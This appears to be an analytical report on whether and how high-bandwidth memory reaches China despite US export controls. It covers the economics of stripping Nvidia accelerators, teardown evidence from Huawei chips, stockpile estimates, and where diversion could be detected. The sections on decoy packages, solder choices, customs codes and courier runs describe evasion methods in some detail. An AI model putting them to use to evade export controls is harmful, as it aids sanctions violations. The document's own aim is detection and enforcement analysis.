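Stripping a working B300 for its memory would lose money. Even if all eight stacks survived and sold for $4,000 each, they would bring in less than a tenth of the chip's price in China. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, puts the mark-up on these servers at five to six times the American price. Even at the American price of $500,000 to $600,000 per server, each chip would be worth about twice its memory.

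An A100 is also worth more whole unless its HBM2E sells for about as much as HBM3E. Used prices suggest older memory sells for far less. 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) reports that the high-memory version of Nvidia's V100, a chip nearly ten years old, sells second-hand for about $200 more than the standard one. The V100 has four HBM2 stacks, so buyers pay only about $50 per stack for the extra capacity. This gives little reason to think old HBM is worth thousands of dollars, although the premium isn't the price of a loose stack.

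The H20 comes closest to being worth stripping for its memory. At its 2025 price and the 2026 price of HBM3E, an owner who broke half the stacks while removing them would earn about as much as by selling the H20 whole. But this compares prices from different years. If the H20's price has doubled since 2025, each surviving stack would have to sell for $6,700 to $8,000 to match a sale, and most H20s contain the older HBM3. Stripping working H20s therefore probably earns less than selling them, although a current price could change that conclusion.

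If half the memory survives removal, stripping an H200 pays only if the chip is worth less than $12,000, which seems very unlikely. 快科技 cites figures from the investment firm a16z showing that H200 rental prices rose 143% between the start of 2026 and October. At an assumed $3 an hour, an H200 rented out continuously would bring in $12,000 in less than six months, before electricity costs, and its owner would still have the chip. These rental figures aren't specific to China, but a shortage of Nvidia chips there should make an H200 more valuable.

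### Dead boards

A broken accelerator is a more plausible source than a working one because its owner gives up less by taking it apart, though how much less depends on what failed. Shilov lists dried-out thermal paste, broken fans, damaged connector pins and faulty power circuits among the problems that repairers can often fix. The processor and its memory may still work in an accelerator with any of these faults.

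If an A100 would be worth $10,400 once repaired and the repair costs $2,800, the owner gains $7,600 when the repair succeeds. The average gain is $3,800 if the chance of success is even and the workshop charges only for successful repairs. Stripping the chip would bring in $2,500, assuming HBM2E stacks sold for $1,000 each and half of the five survived. Repair is the better choice in this example, and the owner can try it before stripping the chip.

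Stripping an accelerator for its memory makes sense when the processor can't be repaired but the memory still works. Shilov says a cracked die or an interposer whose layers have separated can't be repaired, and describes both as relatively rare. A cracked processor die could leave every memory stack intact. A chip with a damaged interposer is less promising, because whatever separated the layers may also have strained the stacks. Shilov also considers it possible for heat to wear out the memory itself, which would make the chip a poor source of memory.

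If a six-stack chip can't be repaired, its salvaged memory only has to cover the cost of removal and testing plus the scrap value of the package. Even at 10% survival, $2,400 of HBM3E might be enough. But the trade would be small. Suppose that for every 500 chips repaired in a month, another 50 were beyond repair and had six good stacks each. If half of those stacks survived removal, workshops would recover 150 a month, enough for about 19 eight-stack accelerators. The number of dead chips should grow as China's accelerators age. Nvidia says it does not support or repair restricted products, so owners of smuggled ones have to use local workshops or scrap them.

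Owners of unwanted chips may be able to unlock them instead of salvaging their memory. The CMP 170HX, an Nvidia card for mining cryptocurrency, has the same processor die as the A100 and HBM2E memory, but Nvidia restricted its computing speed and let owners use only 8 or 10 gigabytes of the memory. The technology site KOCPC describes researchers who removed these restrictions with software alone. Where this works, it recovers both the memory and the processor without damaging the card, which would otherwise look like an ideal source of salvaged memory because its processor is nearly useless.

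### The law after import

The exporter of a genuine accelerator doesn't have to rely on the disputed phrase "dominant function", because an H200 is clearly a processor. The exporter may also not know that someone will later remove the memory, whereas the organiser of a decoy scheme plans the removal from the start.

A US export licence covers only the transaction described in the exporter's application, including the user and the intended use. A licence for ByteDance to run H200s in a data centre would not let it sell the chips' memory to Huawei. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so the public can't tell whether those for the H200 also forbid dismantling or require buyers to account for failed chips. Requiring buyers to account for failed chips would be useful, because those are the ones most worth stripping.

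Most H20s in China arrived without a licence. Wang explains that the American government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need one to export the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its connections to other chips, or both. Unlike the general thresholds for processors, this requirement takes memory into account, but it was addressed to Nvidia, so it doesn't cover another company's decoy. The H20s that Nvidia delivered before the requirement carry no licence conditions.

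Selling a removed stack to another Chinese company still requires a licence, as selling memory from a decoy does. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. An owner that designs its own accelerators, as Alibaba and Baidu do, might therefore need a licence even to move stacks from its H20s to its own chips. The owner could argue that nobody exported the stacks as separate items, so the stacks have no earlier end use to change. BIS does not appear to have addressed this argument publicly.

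The position is simpler for smuggled accelerators, because American regulations prohibit anyone from buying, selling, using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. This covers workshops that repair or strip smuggled H100s. Prosecutors have brought cases over smuggled whole accelerators, but licensed buyers are easier to influence than a repairer in Shenzhen. ByteDance and Tencent want more Nvidia chips, and BIS could refuse them further licences if memory from their H200s turned up in a Huawei product.

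## What teardowns and stack counts say about volume

Traders and analysts have described how memory could reach China, but not how much of it has. Engineers who took apart Huawei's accelerators found Korean memory inside. Analysts have also compared the number of stacks China bought with the number its chipmakers appear to have used, but these counts are uncertain by several million, so they are consistent with either a large diversion or none.

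### What a teardown can identify

A teardown laboratory opens the package, photographs the dies and cuts through a stack to count and measure its layers. Makers usually mark their dies with a name or part code, and engineers can identify an unmarked die by comparing its circuit layout with dies they already know. TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, examined Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra phone, whose memory packages had no maker's name on the outside. The DRAM inside matched a Samsung part that TechInsights had first seen in a Galaxy phone released in February 2023.

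A stack can also be identified electronically. The HBM standard, published by the industry body JEDEC, specifies a register in every stack called DEVICE_ID, which has fields for the maker, the year and week of manufacture, and a serial number. To read it, a laboratory would need suitable equipment and a stack that still responds. Samsung or SK Hynix could then use the serial number to find the stack's first customer. Nobody appears to have published such a check on a Huawei chip.

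### Korean memory in the Ascend 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses. The main findings became public on 3 October. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TSMC had made the processor dies, and the memory was the older HBM2E.

A forum post, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, reproduces more of the Bloomberg report. TechInsights found Samsung and SK Hynix parts in two different samples, so one chip probably had Samsung memory and the other SK Hynix. Two samples can't show how much of the memory in Huawei's total output came from each company.

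TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the same as ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. Samsung said it had no business relationship with the companies named in the US rules. SK Hynix said it had stopped dealing with Huawei in 2020, and repeated this in 2026. Huawei did not respond during a national holiday.

SK Hynix's reply is informative because the company began mass-producing HBM2E in July 2020, only weeks before the strictest restrictions on Huawei took effect that September. Unless Huawei bought the stacks in those weeks, another company probably bought them and passed them on. Patel and colleagues describe the same arrangement for Samsung's memory, with Chinese customers buying it and passing it to Huawei. The teardown therefore suggests that Huawei obtained HBM through intermediaries, possibly in breach of the rules on Huawei,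 but it does not suggest that anyone broke the later rule on HBM or used a decoy.

A stack's production date sets the earliest time it could have left the factory, but neither the date nor the maker's name shows how it reached China. An HBM2E stack made in 2023 might have come from the stockpile, a decoy package or a dismantled Nvidia A100.

Processor dies are easier to trace than memory stacks. TSMC makes each design for a particular customer, so it could trace the dies in Huawei's chips to Sophgo, the intermediary that had ordered them. Samsung sells identical stacks to many customers, so it would need the serial number, or at least a batch number, to trace a stack to its buyer.

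### What would point to diversion

A stack made in 2025 or later would be much stronger evidence of diversion, because by then nobody could lawfully sell it loose to Huawei without an American licence. The date would not show how the stack got there, since it could have come from a decoy, an accelerator or a suitcase of undeclared memory.

Traces of an earlier package would help show where a stack came from. A cross-section might show old resin around the contacts, torn metal pads or solder of two compositions. Bismuth or indium in the older solder would support SemiAnalysis's suspicion about low-temperature solder. Clean contacts would be weaker evidence that a stack had never been packaged before, because a good workshop removes residue before selling a stack. A stack salvaged from an Nvidia chip could also show many of the same traces as one from a decoy.

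No one appears to have published a teardown of an Ascend chip made in 2026. Even the type of memory in the 950PR is disputed. TrendForce relays a Chinese report that the chip uses HBM developed by Huawei, called HiBL 1.0, whereas Epoch AI thinks it has no HBM. The 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C, which supports Epoch AI's view, but a teardown could settle the question.

The 950DT, which needs HBM or something close to it, was not due until the last quarter of 2026. Huawei's roadmap puts the Ascend 960 in 2027, so no laboratory can yet check the reported plan to use Korean memory in the 960DT.

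### Thirteen million stacks

In the best-known estimate of China's supply, Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the HBM rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Other suppliers and methods of shipment bring their total to 13 million. At eight stacks each, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

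AI Frontiers says that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks before the final month, in addition to the 7 million. In Patel and colleagues' figures, Samsung's earlier deliveries were only 4.4 million. Both accounts have the same total, so AI Frontiers probably attributed to Samsung the 1.6 million stacks that came from elsewhere.

Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks, apparently using the same estimate, so the agreement between the three does not independently confirm the number. TrendForce cites a separate report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which says Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production. This is compatible with 13 million stacks but too vague to confirm it.

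The 1.6 million stacks from other suppliers and routes may include some that arrived after the controls. Patel and colleagues repeat the 13 million total after describing the alleged CoAsia shipments of 2025, and do not clearly separate the two. Epoch AI treats all 13 million as bought before the controls, then adds an estimate of HBM smuggled in 2025. If the original total already included those shipments, Epoch AI counted some stacks twice.

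### Subtracting what Huawei used

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The 910B mainly uses four stacks, as did the original Ascend 910, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. If every chip shipped in 2024 was a 910B, finished Ascends from the two years would contain about 7.9 million stacks.

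Huawei also loses memory when packaging fails. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used about 9.8 million stacks to make those chips. For China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, as Patel and colleagues predicted, other Chinese chipmakers would have had to use the remaining 3.2 million. That is about a quarter of the total, which is plausible.

The number of stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026 is

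13 million × h − (4B + 8C) / y

where h is Huawei's share of the stockpile, B and C are the numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs it made from that stockpile, and y is the share of packages that work. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and used them in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. It counts only output from late 2024 and 2025, on the view that Huawei used the stockpile for those chips. With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have had 2.8 million stacks left, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

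The table changes some of these assumptions. The 75% yield comes from industry sources CSIS interviewed, as reported by TrendForce. The other changes are illustrative.

| Assumptions | Stacks left at start of 2026 | 910Cs they could equip |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumptions | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| Packaging yield of 75% | 2.3 million | 215,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 3.6 million | 410,000 |
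| Huawei received 70% of the stacks | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Huawei received all of them | 5.4 million | 540,000 |
| Patel and colleagues' output for 2024 and 2025 | 0.6 million | about 60,000 |
| The same output with a yield of 75% | none | none |

The number of stacks per chip makes a similar difference. Raising or lowering the average by one stack across the 1.3 million Ascends shipped over the two years changes the remainder by 1.6 million stacks. The mix of models could easily change the average. If 100,000 of the Ascends shipped in 2024 were 910Cs instead of 910Bs, Huawei would have used another 500,000 stacks, most of the 0.6 million in the table.

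Huawei's output is also disputed. Patel and colleagues reject a reported figure of 200,000 Ascends as far too low. If Huawei did produce only 200,000 in 2025, all of them 910Cs, and its 2024 output matched Patel and colleagues' estimate, it would have entered 2026 with about 5.9 million stacks. Depending on the inputs, the remaining stock ranges from nothing to almost half of the original 13 million stacks.

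### Comparing supply with output in 2026

A Wall Street Journal report gives the same total as Epoch AI for Huawei's output in 2026, 1.5 million Ascends. That does little to confirm Epoch AI's account of the memory, because half the chips are 950PRs that probably need no HBM. The other 750,000 depend on these sources:

| Source of memory | Chips | Stacks in finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 280,000 910Cs | 2.2 million |
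| Stockpile saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 150,000 910Cs | 1.2 million |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 950DTs | 1.0 million |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs | 0.3 million |

In Epoch AI's model, diversion in 2025 and 2026 accounts for 230,000 accelerators, nearly a third of those with HBM. Epoch AI calls this part of the model highly speculative. It treats unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday as smuggling, though the revenue may have been lawful, and converts the money into memory at $15 per gigabyte. If Epoch AI added the two companies' revenues together, it also double-counted any stack that CoAsia sold to Faraday.

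Epoch AI assumes that smugglers supplied HBM3 or HBM3E in both years and that Huawei put the 2025 supply into 910Cs. But the 910C samples TechInsights examined used HBM2E. That generation, the one in SemiAnalysis's allegation, would fit the 2025 part of the scenario better.

Estimates of domestic memory are just as hard to compare. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT will make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips would need only about half as many stacks, because they are 950DTs, which have four stacks each, while the 910C has eight.

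Even Epoch AI's figure may be too high. Experts told Zakaria in 2025 that the usable share of CXMT's HBM3 would probably stay below 40% until the second half of 2026. Mujtaba then reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the company had delayed HBM3 until then. By October it was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. Unless CXMT's output rose very quickly, Huawei will have to make fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expects or find foreign memory for them.

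Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* relays Bloomberg's report that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. With a packaging yield of 80%, this would take 6 million HBM stacks, more than twice the 2.8 million that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left. If Huawei met the target, the other 3.2 million could have come from diversion, a larger stockpile, or other chipmakers that sold their memory to Huawei. No public count shows that it met the target, and its request that customers find their own HBM suggests a shortage.

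### How much diversion could go unnoticed

A diversion of a million HBM2E stacks could easily go unnoticed in these figures, because lowering Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile from 80% to 70% would change the remainder by more than that. Faraday's extra revenue in early 2025 implies a rough ceiling of 680,000 stacks, which is also within the error, so stack counts cannot test the allegation against CoAsia and Faraday.

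Teardowns and stack counts may be more useful for the newer memory that traders described in 2026. Huawei can't use leftover HBM2E to cover a memory shortage for the 950DT, because even the smaller version of the chip needs faster stacks that hold 24 gigabytes rather than HBM2E's 16. Uncertainty about the old stockpile therefore matters much less.

If Huawei ships 100,000 950DTs and 80% of the packages work, it will have used 500,000 stacks. If CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC had supplied only 200,000 by then, the other 300,000 must have come from elsewhere. To do this calculation for real, an analyst would need reliable figures for both Huawei's shipments and Chinese memory production, which nobody has published.

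Some of those stacks might also be old stock. If 5% of the 13 million were HBM3 in a suitable size, China would have had 650,000 such stacks. Epoch AI's scenario for smuggling in 2026 requires only about 400,000 at the same packaging yield. A trade of that size could go unnoticed until someone opens enough chips and reads the production dates. Diverted memory could also go to one of Huawei's competitors, where a count limited to Ascends would miss it.

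### What the price says about volume

The price of HBM3E in China could have risen to $4,000 a stack whether smugglers were bringing in more memory or less. If the stockpile ran out, buyers would turn to smugglers, raising both the price and the amount smuggled. A crackdown would also raise the price but reduce the amount smuggled.

Some of the rise probably has nothing to do with export controls. According to AI Frontiers, DRAM costs rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because of demand from AI. China Electronics News (2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than eight times what it was a year earlier, and attributes the growth to higher prices, strong demand and greater output. Even if CXMT sold twice as much memory, its average revenue per unit would still have more than quadrupled. A shift to more expensive products could explain some of that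 increase, but almost none of it came from HBM.

A five- to tenfold rise in the price of smuggled HBM3E is therefore less surprising than it seems. HBM makers sell much of their output under long-term contracts, so HBM prices need not follow those of ordinary DRAM. But a smuggler buying small quantities outside those contracts would probably have paid more too.

The broker's price of $4,000 a stack suggests small sales. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, and its four stacks would cost $16,000 at the broker's price. A customer might pay that to finish a few hundred accelerators if it already had the processors, but Huawei could hardly build its main product line on memory that expensive. At that price, 250,000 stacks would cost $1 billion, roughly what AI Frontiers thinks Chinese companies paid for 7 million older stacks in December 2024. A company ordering tens of thousands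 of stacks would probably negotiate a lower price, but no one has reported what such an order costs.

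## Where such shipments could be detected

A stack shipped in a decoy package for use in a Chinese accelerator goes from the memory maker, sometimes through a distributor, to a design firm and a packaging firm. The finished package then passes through Hong Kong and crosses the mainland border. People at each point have different records and would notice different warning signs. A sign is most useful when few honest transactions share it, because someone has to investigate every false alarm.

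### The order book

To use HBM, a chip designer has to build a matching memory interface into its processor, test the processor with sample stacks and forecast how many stacks it will need. The memory maker therefore usually learns a good deal about a product before shipping memory for it in volume.

The warning sign is a large order of top-grade memory for a processor with no apparent buyers. The memory supplier's sales team could ask which server makers have tested the processor, what software runs on it and how fast it reads from the memory. A designer with a real product would have measured that speed early.

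A young company with a genuine chip may also have unfinished software and no public customers, so any one of these signs alone would often mislead a maker. Order size helps the maker judge, because a prototype might need only a few hundred stacks, while 100,000 are enough for mass production, and by then a real product should have buyers. Honest customers also report faults and return failed stacks for analysis, so a company that buys tens of thousands of stacks and never reports a fault is probably not using them.

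Suppose a memory maker has 100 small customers and two of them order decoys. If its questions catch 80% of decoys but also raise doubts about 10% of honest customers, it will investigate about 11 companies, one or two of them probably guilty. These numbers are illustrative, but a maker could handle that many inquiries, and an honest company can clear itself by demonstrating a working chip. Turning away a suspicious customer also costs the maker little while HBM is scarce, because someone else will buy the stacks.

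If a distributor handles the sale, the maker may see only the distributor's total order. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded distributors from License Exception HBM because it thought diversion was more likely when they took part, and because it wanted the exporter to know who had designed the finished chip. Outside that exception, a distributor can still sell loose stacks to a design firm in Taiwan. The distributor's invoices show who bought how many stacks, which is far more useful than a jump in its total revenue. HBM has so few buyers that naming the designer behind each order would add little work.

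### Design and assembly

A design-service firm sees the client's circuit design, test results and delivery address. It can work out whether the processor could ever use the bandwidth of the memory stacks beside it. A client who wants only the memory has no reason to care whether the processors work, so the firm may also notice that the client doesn't specify how to test them or argue about the ones that fail. Few genuine clients would behave this way, so false alarms should be rare.

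This check works only if the design-service firm is independent of the scheme. The firm in the 2025 allegation was a suspect. In the traders' account, the smuggler owns the design firm, so nobody there has any reason to report the scheme.

A smuggler would find it harder to avoid using an outside packaging firm, because few companies can mount HBM on an interposer. The packaging firm's engineers know which memory they are handling, which solder goes beneath it and whether the client wants underfill. An order to omit underfill or use low-temperature solder beneath live stacks would be very unusual in volume production. Thousands of packages with live HBM3E and no underfill would be hard to explain. Engineers build such packages for experiments, but only in small numbers, and for mechanical tests they can use dummy stacks with no working memory.

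A packaging firm could compare the value of the memory to the value of the processor in the same package. If the client supplies the memory, the firm won't see its price but can estimate it from the part number. At an assumed contract price of $500 each, four HBM3E stacks cost $2,000, while a small processor die made with an old process might cost $20. Some network chips also have memory worth more than their logic, so checking only this ratio would flag a few honest clients, but a ratio of 100 to 1 would still justify asking who buys the processor.

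A smuggler could avoid suspicion by ordering ordinary underfill and accepting more broken stacks. Suppose this cut the share of stacks that survive from 60% to 30%. If each stack shipped had a total cost of $1,000 and each surviving stack sold for $4,000, the average profit per stack shipped would fall from $1,400 to $200. Scrutiny at packaging firms could therefore damage the trade even if it exposed no decoys.

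The trade may become easier to notice as it grows, as the smuggler quoted by 서 feared. Packaging firms might notice first, because several unknown design firms with similar weak processors would stand out more than a single one would.

### Two tariff codes

Customs declarations use the Harmonized System, an international classification in which the first six digits of each code are the same in nearly every country. Loose HBM belongs under 8542.32, the code for memories, while 8542.31 covers processors "whether or not combined with memories", according to Treayo's tariff reference page *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423130 (Multichip integrated circuits)?*.

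A decoy package therefore moves from the memory code to the processor code when the packaging firm joins the two parts. An exporter who describes it as a processor uses the same code as someone shipping a genuine processor with HBM. The declaration gives value, quantity and weight, but the code is the same whether a processor has eight HBM stacks or none. Taiwan and Hong Kong use the same six digits, so their statistics at that level don't distinguish them either.

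South Korea adds four digits of its own to these codes and has separate lines for multichip processors (8542313000) and multichip memories (8542323000). Korean records should therefore separate loose HBM from HBM packaged with a processor, although both lines also include many other products. Treayo's *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423230 (Multichip integrated circuits)?* gives the units for the memory line as number and kilograms. Other countries subdivide memories differently. The Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 8542.32* shows a Japanese line for cased memories other than DRAM and ROM (read-only memory). These finer divisions can't reveal a decoy, because exporters don't declare it as memory.

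Customs authorities might still catch a decoy using the Harmonized System's notes, which define a multichip circuit as chips combined "to all intents and purposes indivisibly". A package built so that the memory comes off easily arguably doesn't meet this definition, in which case a customs authority could classify the memory separately. No authority appears to have tried this argument. An inspector would first have to learn how the packaging firm built the package, which isn't visible from outside.

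### Looking for memory in trade statistics

Analysts already use Korean export statistics to track HBM, even though it has no code of its own. 김 (2026), in *수출 하방 받치는 HBM 등 복합구조칩·SSD…11개월째 세자릿수↑*, explains that most HBM is counted under multi-chip packages (MCPs), which include both memory and logic chips. Korea exported $114.2 billion of MCPs in the first 11 months of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025 and about a quarter of its chip exports.

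The Korean data company Aicel narrows this down by where the exports come from. It estimates that SK Hynix's main production bases, Icheon and Cheongju, exported about $1.29 billion of MCPs in January 2025, Chiang and Strom report in the trade paper Digitimes. This was more than double the figure a year earlier but 29.8% below December's. The fall came in the first full month in which exporters had to comply with the HBM rule, but it may have had other causes. Some analysts thought that HBM sales were becoming more seasonal, and January also had fewer working days.

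SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook Sample* (2026) uses Korean exports as evidence that HBM consumption keeps growing. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported a later finding from the same series that HBM shipments had shifted sharply from Taiwan to Malaysia. Both analyses track loose HBM stacks shipped to where firms package them. No published analysis appears to have looked for HBM inside exported processors.

Lawful trade has changed so much that a diverted shipment would be hard to spot even on its first leg, out of Korea. According to the Bank of Korea, Taiwan's share of Korean memory chip exports rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 28.6% in 2025, as TSMC packaged more memory for Nvidia. Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth* reports that Korean chip exports to Malaysia grew 99.3% in the first ten months of 2025, while those to Hong Kong fell more than 14%. The fall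 in exports to Hong Kong is weak evidence about the use of decoys, because a stack bound for a Taiwanese packaging firm leaves Korea as a shipment to Taiwan.

At $500 each, 100,000 stacks are worth $50 million, or about 0.4% of Korea's MCP exports in November 2026. The monthly total can easily change by many times that amount for ordinary reasons.

Value per kilogram might seem a better test because HBM is so light. Korea exported 3,242 tonnes of semiconductors in April 2026, according to TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026). Dividing the average monthly value of its chip exports that year by this weight gives about $13,000 per kilogram. The other rows in the table use assumed prices and weights.

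| Goods | Value each | Weight each | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Korean chip export | n/a | n/a | about $13,000 |
| Loose HBM3E stack | $500 | 0.2 g | $2.5 million |
| Decoy with four stacks, at its full value | $2,050 | 50 g | $41,000 |
| Ordinary server processor | $2,000 | 50 g | $40,000 |
| The same decoy, valued as a cheap processor | $50 | 50 g | $1,000 |

A consignment of loose stacks would stand out because its value by weight would be nearly 200 times the average. Packaging removes most of this difference, since the substrate and metal lid weigh far more than the memory. A decoy declared at its full value looks like a decent server processor, and one declared at $50 looks like a cheap processor. An investigator could show that the $50 figure was too low by comparing it with what the design firm paid for its memory, but customs officers don't normally have that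 invoice.

Rising prices make unusual values even harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) found that the value of world memory exports reached a record in April while the volume was little changed from a year earlier, so a sudden increase in value per unit was normal that spring.

The most promising test uses Korea's separate tariff line for multichip processors, 8542313000. An analyst could search exports to Hong Kong under that code for a new flow with an unusual unit value. If Korea normally sends few such chips there, even a modest decoy trade might show up. The test would miss every decoy made in Taiwan or Southeast Asia, and a genuine new product would look much the same as a decoy.

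Analysts could first test their methods on the stockpiling of December 2024, when the memory was shipped openly and in bulk. A method that can't detect that stockpiling in Korean exports to China has little chance of detecting 100,000 stacks inside processors.

### A hundred thousand stacks in Hong Kong

With four stacks in each decoy package, 100,000 stacks fill 25,000 packages. If each package measures 50 by 50 by 5 millimetres, their combined volume is about 0.3 cubic metres. Trays and boxes might bring this to 1.5 cubic metres, which fits on one or two pallets. At 50 grams each, the packages weigh 1.25 tonnes in total.

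China and Hong Kong took 51.7% of Korea's chip exports by value in the first 11 months of 2024, according to TrendForce. If they took only 40% by weight in 2026, they would have received about 1,300 tonnes in April from Korea alone. The whole decoy shipment would be about 0.1% of that. Hong Kong also receives chips from Taiwan, Malaysia and elsewhere, and imports roughly $200 billion of integrated circuits in a typical recent year. At full value, the decoys would be about 0.03% of those imports.

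Hong Kong officials could look for a trading company that has no server business but imports thousands of unknown server processors. But Hong Kong has many trading companies, and reselling other people's chips is an ordinary business there. Importers also have 14 days after the goods arrive to file most declarations, and a courier could take the packages across the border before then.

Suppose the smuggler divides the packages into 50 consignments and Hong Kong receives a million chip consignments a year. A screening rule that catches all 50 but also flags 1% of legitimate consignments would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 200 would be real, compared with about one in seven in the example of the memory maker's customers. Customs officers would also need to see inside the packages. An X-ray could reveal memory stacks, but many legitimate processors contain them too.

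Hong Kong's government enforces its own controls on strategic goods but not American ones. American officials would probably first need a company's name from a packaging firm or an informant. Shipping records are a poor place to begin, but they could then be very useful for following that company's goods.

### The mainland border

If couriers carry 200 packages at a time, as in the earlier example, each load weighs 10 kilograms and the whole shipment takes 125 trips. Several hundred thousand people cross between Hong Kong and Shenzhen on a typical day. If officers searched one traveller in 1,000 at random, they would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one of the 125 couriers.

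A search would produce few false alarms, since travelers rarely carry 200 identical server processors for personal use. Officers may also use travel patterns or tips to choose whom to search, which would greatly improve their chances of finding a shipment. But Chinese customs officers are looking for unpaid tax and undeclared goods, and have no duty to enforce an American rule against exporting memory that Chinese companies badly need. They might seize a load without American or Korean investigators hearing of it, so the lack of reported seizures doesn't show that none has happened.

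### Reading a stack's serial number

The serial number in a stack's DEVICE_ID register is stored in the base die, so it stays with the stack when someone removes the memory from a package. A packaging firm with suitable test equipment can read the number, and so can the designer of a processor that uses the stack. A data-centre operator usually can't unless the designer's software displays it. Tracing the stack still depends on the memory maker's sales records.

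Samsung and SK Hynix need such records to investigate faulty parts. Neither appears to have said publicly whether it traces stacks after sale or checks the numbers of stacks found in China. A company might prefer not to look, because if it learned that a customer was diverting memory, it would have to stop supplying that customer.

An investigator could buy a loose HBM3E stack from a Shenzhen broker and ask the maker to identify the original buyer from its serial number. If the maker had sold it to a small design firm, it probably came from a decoy. A sale for use in Nvidia's products would suggest that the stack was salvaged from an accelerator, and a sale to a Chinese company in 2024 would suggest that it came from the stockpile.

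A serial number could still lead to the wrong company. An employee at a packaging firm might steal stacks or sell ones that the firm had written off, and the maker's records would then point to an honest customer. The unit count in License Exception HBM guards against such losses, but most packaging work falls outside that exception. Several stacks traced to the same obscure design firm would be much better evidence than one.

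Investigators could also read the numbers in finished accelerators. A fairly small sample could show whether diverted memory is present. In Epoch AI's scenario for 2026, one in four Ascend 950DTs contains smuggled HBM. At that rate, a random sample of ten would have a 94% chance of including at least one chip with smuggled memory. The chance would be lower if all ten came from the same batch.

This evidence arrives only after the memory is in use. False alarms would be rare, though, because a maker's record of a 2026 sale to a company outside China would rule out the old stockpile as the source. The evidence could also help investigators stop the next order.

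### Why location checks lose the memory

A location check tests whether an accelerator is where its owner says it is. In one common design, the processor holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends it a random number over the internet, and the processor signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the processor, and the reply time sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

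A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If an accelerator's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the accelerator can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. Network delays can make an accelerator seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer than the speed of light allows, unless someone has copied its key.

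An HBM stack plays no part in a location check because it has no network connection and runs no software, and its serial number is not a secret key. When someone removes the stack, the key stays in the old processor. The designer of the new accelerator controls whether it responds to a check, and Huawei has no reason to take part in an American one.

A check could still detect that an accelerator stripped of its memory had stopped responding. But accelerators also stop responding when they break, when their owners replace them or when a network fails. If 5% of a data centre's 10,000 accelerators failed or went offline in a year, an inspector would have 500 to explain, and perhaps only a few would have had their memory removed. Asking the owner to present the chips would quickly show which ones, since a broken accelerator normally still has its memory stacks.

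Location checks are even less effective against decoys. A smuggler who designs the decoy processor has no reason to include a location check, and a rule that required checks only in powerful accelerators would not cover the decoy. Memory makers could in principle build a lock into the base die so that a stack worked only with its original processor. This would make removed memory useless, but the makers and their customers would have to agree on a design, and packaging firms would need a secure way to match each stack to its processor. Stacks already in circulation would still lack the lock.

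### The best places to look

The packaging firm has the best chance of detecting memory in decoy packages before export. It handles both the expensive stacks and the weak processor, and the details that make the memory easy to remove are unusual enough that checking for them would cause few false alarms. The memory maker's chance is nearly as good because it has fewer customers to check and can demand proof that the processor works. Asking for this proof would also expose a smuggler who used ordinary underfill. A well-prepared client could deceive either company, so it would help if the two compared what the client had told them.

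Orders for accelerators that are later dismantled for their memory look normal at these points, because the product ordered is genuine. If the buyer has a licence, an inspector could count its accelerators, including broken ones, and check that the memory is still in them. But most H20s entered China without licence conditions, and the owners of smuggled chips won't cooperate with inspections. For those chips, the best chance of detection is probably to buy loose memory stacks or finished Chinese accelerators and ask the memory makers to trace the serial numbers.

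## Enforcement so far and proposed changes

No government appears to have publicly charged, fined or blacklisted anyone for diverting HBM. By early December 2026, American, South Korean and Taiwanese authorities had announced no such case, and no investigation in response to The Information's November report. The press may have missed a minor customs penalty, or an American indictment may be sealed until an arrest.

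In the most recent official count, a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The departments did not mention memory. They also reported an eighteen-fold increase in export control fines over the Biden administration, but that figure covers all controlled goods.

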